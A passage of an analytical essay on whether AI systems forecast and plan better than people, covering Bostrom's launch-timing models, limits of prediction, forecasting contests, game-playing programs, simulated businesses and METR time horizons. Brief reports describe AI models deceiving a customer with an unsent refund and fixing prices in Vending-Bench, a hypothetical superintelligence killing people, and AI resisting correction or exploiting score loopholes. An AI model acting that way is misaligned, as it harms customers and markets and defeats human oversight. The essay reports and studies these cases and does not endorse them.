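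Even 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare death rates reliably. American drivers cause an average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 over this distance. A human fleet would therefore have had roughly an even chance of driving it without a death.

Statisticians have a rule that after *n* independent trials without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A million safe decisions can't rule out a disaster once in every 330,000 decisions. If all the copies of an AI share one hidden fault, their decisions aren't independent, and the record is weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

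The three comparisons do support the claim that AI can reduce ordinary errors, such as a radiologist overlooking a shadow or a driver glancing away at a junction. In all three, the task has clear limits, somebody eventually learns the right answer, and developers can use that answer to improve the system. Nobody can collect a record of right answers for a task that no one has attempted, such as releasing an engineered microbe into the sea. People have no record at that task either, so a defender of AI can fairly ask why people should do better. But without AI, people might never have been able to attempt it.

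LeCun's favourite comparison has the same limit. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported (Park, 2026). Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied the crashes. The Tenerife crash killed hundreds of people, but the industry survived. Airlines then standardised the words that crews and controllers use for take-off, and trained junior crew to challenge their captains. AI could become safer in the same way, provided its early accidents are also small enough for people to recover from.

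### The cost of leaving people in charge

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on what people can't yet do rather than on error rates. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most such deaths. An "aligned" superintelligence, meaning one with the right aims, could also advise governments on the likely consequences of their largest decisions and help them avoid wars. He compares building a superintelligence to heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the patient will die fairly soon without it.

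His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, the average is 42 years, made up of a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of none.

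Hardly anyone would take that gamble, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. The model treats the thousandth extra year as being worth as much as the first, and his later versions drop that assumption. If the superintelligence added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a constant yearly risk of death m and a discount rate ρ, the value of a person's remaining life is

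1 / (m + ρ)

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, Bostrom's medium setting, this comes to about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the break-even risk is about 44 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise again, to 72 per cent. In many of his fuller models, the best policy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years of safety work before full deployment.

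The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people. Bostrom counts only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about later generations would accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom leaves that calculation for future work.

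Bostrom claims that AI could be far more dangerous than people on the day of its launch and still be worth the risk, because people can't cure ageing without it. The models don't show that a superintelligence would make fewer or smaller mistakes than people. The variable x in the models covers every way a launch could kill everyone, including honest errors and wrong aims.

### Better reasoning doesn't correct a wrong aim

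Pinker argues that a clever machine needn't want to dominate anyone, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something." The same distinction is the main objection to treating competence as safety, since being smart doesn't guarantee good goals either. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, makes a similar argument to Pinker's. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, and some of them a drive to dominate, but AI systems never went through it. On this view, a machine would lack some of the worst human motives, which have done more harm through war than fatigue has.

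But if intelligence doesn't determine an AI's goals, a more intelligent AI won't necessarily have good ones. The AI at the dam might do the harm knowingly, like the hospital AI with the wrong aim. It could resist correction without a survival instinct, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot would. LeCun's answer is to design the goals properly. He expects people to build superintelligence gradually so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks they give it, and says we will be "their boss", according to Entrepreneur. But the people in charge could still have harmful motives. The worst case LeCun and Zador describe is a third world war fought by superintelligent robots under human command.

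A system's good record might reveal little about its aims. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one ending of *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and brings unprecedented stability, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people have become an impediment. Anyone who had counted its errors until that spring would have judged it much safer than the people it replaced. Pinker doesn't find the story believable, but his argument about elementary blunders doesn't apply to it, because the AI makes none.

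Suppose human mistakes do 100 units of harm a year, and an AI that took over the same decisions would do 10, saving 90. If the AI acting on a wrong aim would do 10,000 units of harm, it is the safer choice only if the chance of that happening is below 0.9 per cent a year. An AI's record of reading mammograms or driving taxis provides almost no evidence about that chance, because reading a scan well or avoiding a crash serves nearly any aim the AI might have. Tests of how a system behaves when it believes nobody is checking would provide more.

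## How far ahead any mind can predict

An AI can plan only as well as it can predict the results of its actions, whatever its aims are. Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on any superintelligence into six kinds: physics, the pace of real events, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic.

The limits from physics are exact but distant. For example, erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

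E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Today's chips use thousands of times the minimum energy. The pace of real events limits an AI much sooner, because it has to wait for anything it can't simulate precisely enough, which may include living organisms, economies and whole societies.

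Some all-purpose methods are logically impossible. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine whether any given program will ever stop running. Engineers can still prove that particular programs stop, so the theorem seldom limits their work. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, also identifies limits, but these often apply only in the worst case. A delivery company can't always find the shortest route between its customers, but a route 1 per cent longer is usually good enough.

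In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how quickly any method can solve a problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of rules that each involve three of them. The task is to find a combination that satisfies every rule. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million for 20 statements and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The hypothesis held that the work must grow exponentially with n, whatever the method. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer checked OpenAI's proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

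The refutation doesn't make such problems easy. If the work grew as 2 to the power √n, for instance, 10,000 statements would still need more than 10³⁰ steps. But unlike Turing's theorem, the hypothesis was never proved, and a list of things no superintelligence could do is only as reliable as the proofs behind it. Genewein and colleagues admit that even the well-understood limits rarely settle practical questions. Nobody can tell from those limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750.

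### Facts that nobody has

More computing power doesn't help when the necessary facts are missing. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue that missing facts are a common obstacle in public policy and medicine, and that AI is not on course to overcome it.

One of their examples is an American election poll from May 2024. Of the people who answered, 54.4 per cent supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of those the pollsters approached had answered. If r is the share who respond, s is support among them and u is support among everyone else, then

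total support = r · s + (1 − r) · u

The poll measures r and s but contains no information about u. If u could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, Trump's total support could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

Pollsters get a precise figure by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. If they assumed only that the two groups differ by at most five percentage points, they could conclude only that support for Trump was between about 49 and 59 per cent, which leaves open whether he had a majority. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

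Planners face the same difficulty when they try to learn from experience. If a patient takes one drug, nobody can observe what another drug would have done for that patient. A company that built its factory in Poland never finds out how one in Portugal would have done. Randomised trials help with drugs because doctors can compare large groups of patients, but no government can run such a trial on its own foreign policy.

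Dominitz and Manski found that published machine-learning research mostly fills gaps in data with the same questionable assumptions that statisticians use. They accept that a future kind of AI might do better in ways people can't yet imagine. Their argument applies most strongly to an AI that only analyses existing data. An AI that can act could collect new data, for instance by persuading some of the voters who didn't answer a poll to respond, but it still couldn't observe what would have happened if someone had built a factory that was never built.

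### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

Even with no data missing, measurements are never perfect. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If the error at the start is δ, then after a time t it is roughly δ · e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast is useful. λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm.

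A weather forecast might start with temperatures wrong by 0.1 degrees and become useless once they are wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error has to double five times to grow that much. If it doubles every two days, its growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day and the horizon is ten days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the horizon by ln(1,000) ÷ 0.35, or about 20 days. Extending it by another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original ones.

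Better measurements extend real weather forecasts by less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes a single growth rate, but errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error about a continent-wide weather system may take days to double, while an error about one thundercloud can double within hours. Finer measurements reduce errors in smaller features, so each improvement extends the forecast by less. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that such a system may have a prediction horizon that no improvement in measurement can extend.

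A standard theory of turbulence shows how this could happen. Features half as wide change in about 63 per cent of the time. If getting the largest features right buys five days, the next size down buys 3.1 more, the next 2.0 and so on:

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The five days is only an illustration, but the sum is finite whatever number replaces it. Even a superintelligence with a thermometer in every cubic centimetre of air could therefore predict the weather only a limited time ahead.

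### Low ceilings, and ways around them

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues from chaos theory that people can be close to the best possible performance for two reasons. A task may be so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or it may have a "low ceiling", meaning it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The paper puts many long-range predictions in the second group. After about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages. Quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty in every measurement, and small errors keep doubling in a chaotic system. An error as wide as an atom grows to nearly a metre after only 33 doublings.

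Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but we can look up how often it rains there in June. A superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. But sometimes the averages themselves shift unpredictably.

A planner can often manage without a forecast, either by adjusting as events unfold, as a pinball player does, or by preparing in advance, such as by building a roof before a storm.

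One reader called chaotic systems "steerable" because the error growth that ruins a forecast also magnifies a deliberate push. If errors double every two days, a push made 20 days earlier can be a thousand times smaller and have the same effect. But the planner must know where the push will lead, so its measurement errors have to be even smaller than the push. It also soon loses control unless it keeps making corrections, and if it can check and correct every day, it hardly needs the long forecast.

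Another reader pointed out that people who react quickly could cancel an AI's small pushes with much less intelligence than it took to plan them. They could also make some decisions at random, as a good penalty taker does, so that the AI can't predict them. This would help against an AI whose plan depends on knowing their next move, but not much against one that has the advantage whatever they do.

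A limit on prediction need not be close to the human level. AI has recently made large gains in forecasting hurricanes, which are highly chaotic. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Up to 6 September, the model was as much as 30 per cent better at predicting storms' paths five days ahead, but only about as good at predicting their strength.

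An extra day is about what the formula gives, since cutting errors by 30 per cent gains one day if they double every two days. A day is a long time when a city has to evacuate. The centre's forecasters had been using AI models since June 2025, so on storm paths the tool alone did better than people who could consult it.

### ForecastBench

Human affairs have no equation like the weather's, so researchers measure predictability by holding contests. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

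p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. When the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will average a score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent will average 0.22. Because most of the score is luck, it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from very good ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In results up to October 2025, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

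In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, a few months earlier than expected. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear 41 per cent of the time between equally good forecasters. For the others it was about 0.15. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which matter more because they often need judgement about one-off events rather than a quick look at past data.

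A p-value of 0.41 means the contest couldn't detect a difference between the two forecasters, though one may still be better. Still, few people had expected even this result so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

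Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes three main objections in *Not So Fast*. The first is that improving machines are being compared with human forecasts that date from July 2024. The newest systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions, so FRI has to adjust for the questions' difficulty, and it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

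Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The complaint is fair, since randomised research has found that teams beat individuals. But according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the benchmark uses the group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. The best AI systems also pool several forecasts.

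### Did the machines copy the market?

The third objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. On a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36 per cent. ForecastBench gives forecasters these prices. GPT-4.5, an older model, made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

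In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out what copying alone would achieve. The scores below are from August 2026 and use ForecastBench's scale, on which 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
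| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 AI entries that Dominus tested, 442 forecast significantly worse than the market price they were shown, so they would have done better to copy it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from a little-known publisher, similarly found that leading models added almost no information to the price, while superforecasters did add some.

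Cassi's system, by contrast, scored well above the copying line, as did the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. In 527 tests, a few entries will look good by luck, and neither result remains statistically significant after correcting for this. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less well for Cassi, which FRI singled out because it was already at the top of the same table.

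The human result has a weakness too, because it rests on only 57 market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3 in April. By August it had fallen to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to a change in the pool of questions that sets the scale, so comparing April's human score with August's AI score gives the wrong answer.

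Copying market prices matters here because a planner often needs forecasts on subjects where no market exists. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. In September 2025 the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was for a time below 90 per cent. The superforecasters were right, but on one decision the Brier score is 0.006 for a forecast of 92 per cent and 0 for 100 per cent, so an example like this can't show much.

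FRI promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would answer the first objection. It doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

### The Metaculus tournaments

In the same reply, Good Judgment praised Metaculus, a forecasting website, for keeping its human comparison up to date, and noted that professionals had won every contest there by a large margin, which was true of the results published by then. The next results came in September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the spring tournament.

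Metaculus ran a contest among 173 AI forecasters, or bots, most of which outside developers had entered, and had ten professionals answer 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. Metaculus then pooled the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

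100 · ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the humans gave. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18 per cent lower than the humans', and a score of −1 means about 1 per cent lower.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
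| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring the professionals were still ahead, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may really have been slightly better. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

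By summer, only four of them did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two teams. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, so adding weak forecasters lowered the score.

The table is stronger evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up, because people and machines answered the same questions at the same time. But it is weak evidence about what happens next, because the bots showed no clear improvement for four tournaments and then nearly closed the gap. The last change, from −1.25 to −0.26, could easily be chance.

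In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, revises his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, including first. He now thinks judgement matters less than he supposed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

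### From months to years

So far, AI has been as accurate as trained people at such forecasts, which fits both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform them, and it hasn't yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, treats the next two years as the real test. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. If it keeps improving well past them, people should expect it to do the same in other skills.

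However, the test's result depends on which questions it uses. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, which leaves hardly any room to beat the crowd. AI could stop improving on such questions because the remaining errors are due to luck, and still have much room to improve on questions where good forecasters disagree.

Most of the evidence also concerns events only weeks or months away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, so specialist knowledge gave no general advantage over those three years. This fits the idea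 that skill counts for less at long range, but both groups were human, so the result can't show how a much more capable forecaster would have done.

Planners also need to predict what will happen if they do one thing instead of another, an ability these contests rarely measure. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when FRI tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

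Predicting the effects of a decision is harder still. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the party wins doesn't show that electing it would do any damage. This is the same problem as Dominitz and Manski's missing factory. FRI plans to study it with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. Nobody can do that with a country, so good results in the game would be encouraging but not conclusive.

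Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. Skill at forecasting elections and car sales evidently doesn't carry over to every subject, so these tournaments give little reason for confidence in a plan that depends on the state of AI in 2030.

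Parity over a few months may still matter a great deal for plans that last years. A company that reviews its strategy every quarter makes 20 decisions in five years, and for most of them it needs to see only a few months ahead. As with the company that grew by 12 per cent a year instead of 10, slightly better choices at each review could add up to a large lead. The exceptions are commitments that nobody can reverse, such as a dam or a war. These depend on a forecast made at the start, so the limits on long-range prediction apply in full.

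Speed could matter even when accuracy is equal. If an AI needs half an hour for a forecast and a person needs a 40-hour week, the AI can examine 80 courses of action while the person examines one. People who use the same AI can also examine all 80, so the contests so far can't show whether they would fall behind.

A better contest would put the same questions to AI alone and to teams of superforecasters with AI tools, at horizons from one month to five years. If the AI's lead vanished at the longer horizons, or the teams matched it throughout, that would support Barak and Edelman's view that people can keep pace. A clear AI lead over the aided teams on questions that look years ahead, especially conditional ones, would seriously weaken their case.

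## Whether AI plans better than people, alone or aided

Besides making good forecasts, planners have to think of possible actions, choose among them and change the plan when something goes wrong. Games were the first area in which AI did all of this better than people.

### Games

AlphaGo planned its moves with a search that explored the most likely lines of play, using one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. In 2016 it played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge of the board, although players learn as children to make that kind of move on the third or fourth. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), players thought the program's operator might have made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

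AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days, without using human games. It rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

Poker is harder to plan because players can't see each other's cards, and anyone who bets high only on good hands gives those hands away. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which mixes honest bets and bluffs so that no opponent can exploit it. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy s* comes with a guarantee:

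u(s*, t) ≥ v for every opposing strategy t

Here u is the strategy's average winnings and v is the value of the game, which is zero in poker if the players take turns going first. In 2017 Libratus won almost $1.8 million in chips from four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It often made bets much larger than the pot, which top players rarely did at the time.

The same guarantee would protect people who worked out an equilibrium strategy and stuck to it. Even a superintelligence couldn't beat them at two-player poker in the long run. But the guarantee doesn't cover games with more players or games in which both sides can gain, which include most business and politics. Programs have still done well in such games. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them.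 Over 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of people who had played more than once. That is a very good result, but Cicero was far less dominant than AlphaGo.

These programs had advantages that planners outside games lack. AlphaGo knew what position would follow each move, whereas a company that cuts its prices doesn't know what its rivals will do. Game programs can also start again as often as they like. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the computer game Dota 2 in 2019, had played against itself for the equivalent of 45,000 years. At 45 minutes a game, that is enough time for about 500 million games, but only 4,500 ten-year business plans.

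A game also has a clear score, so a program can keep any change that wins more often. Outside games, the score usually only approximates what people want. Dharna and colleagues point out that the process that finds brilliant new strategies also finds loopholes in the score. Even in Go, the best programs make blunders that a beginner would avoid.

Newer models need much less practice. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, describes ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. Most of its lost marks therefore seem to have come from forgetting rather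 than bad planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report similarly fast progress at *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. The best models had trouble completing it at first, but six months later they won more than nine in ten runs at the basic difficulty.

AI therefore seems able to plan where it has not practised millions of times. But these games still have fixed rules and a definite goal, even if the player has to discover them.

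### Simulated businesses

A simulated business also has a clear score, but the score depends on months of small decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried.

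Some runs failed badly, which the average doesn't show. In one, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model running out of memory, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year and reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with about $8,000. The company estimated that a good player could make around $63,000, so the models may have far outperformed a casual human player while falling far short of the best possible result. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund that it never sent and fixed prices with rival machines. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, so this behaviour came from a wrong aim rather than a mistake.

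Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Later models have improved a great deal, but a simulation without customers who push for discounts would still overestimate how well a model could run a shop.

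### The venture tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested one part of strategy, choosing between other people's plans, on real ventures. Over three days in autumn 2025, before anyone knew the results, models and people predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. They all read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far.

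Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or a search engine.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
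|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's five favourite projects with the money raised by the five most successful ones. (Elsewhere the paper says that the best investor put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, but its detailed results give 67.)

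The best model clearly beat the managers on the full ranking. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since a lead that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The managers ranked the projects badly overall but picked the winners about as well as the leading models did. This last result depends heavily on one project, which raised $481,926, about 41 per cent of the top five's total, so anyone who put it among their favourites was almost halfway to a perfect score.

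Bigger models weren't always better. Google's Gemma model with 4 billion parameters beat the version with 27 billion, and Claude models finished near the bottom despite doing well on most other tests. The test used only 30 projects, so some of this is probably luck. When the researchers repeated it on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models did slightly worse, though the same ones tended to lead.

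The results support the view that AI can screen business ideas better than most managers, but they are weaker evidence about planning. The forecasters in the tournament didn't have to invent a venture or run one, and the outcomes were known within weeks. A company choosing what to build for the next decade has to do both, and to predict much further ahead.

### How long a task can AI finish?

An AI that does a week's work without help has to make and revise plans along the way. At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The method assumes that a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person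 t hours follows a curve such as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes around the start of 2026. METR published its latest update in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from under five hours to 40 hours takes about three doublings, or 11 months.

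A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds only half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours, so nobody can hand it a week's work and expect to get it back finished. If β is 1, for example, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 10-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person 24 minutes. People who need a plan to work the first time may care more about the 24-minute figure.

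The trend is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR had consistently timed unusually fast or slow people, the horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a figure of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The latest gains are on longer tasks, so this doesn't explain them.

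A more serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Company staff may give AI messier problems, which are more like a planner's work, and judge the results more strictly than a benchmark does, so the gap does not show that either set of figures is wrong.

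METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Three tests of research judgement

Research is a useful test of planning because a researcher has to decide what to try before knowing what will work. The results of three tests in the second half of 2026 seem to conflict on how well AI does this.

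The most favourable evidence comes from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same AI coder and computing budget. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments.

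Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it needs about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieves in 40 hours. Each attempt cost $282, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

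*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used 92 pairs on which they had clear and confident preferences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing. Most models were closer to 50 per cent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders in general tests of AI agents.

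Disagreement among the experts doesn't explain the low scores. Suppose each expert picks the proposal that most of the field would prefer with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which comes to 77 per cent when q is about 0.87. A model that always knew the field's preference would score about 87 per cent, and a model that scores 60 knows it only about 64 per cent of the time. The field could be wrong, of course. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts and not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also lose marks.

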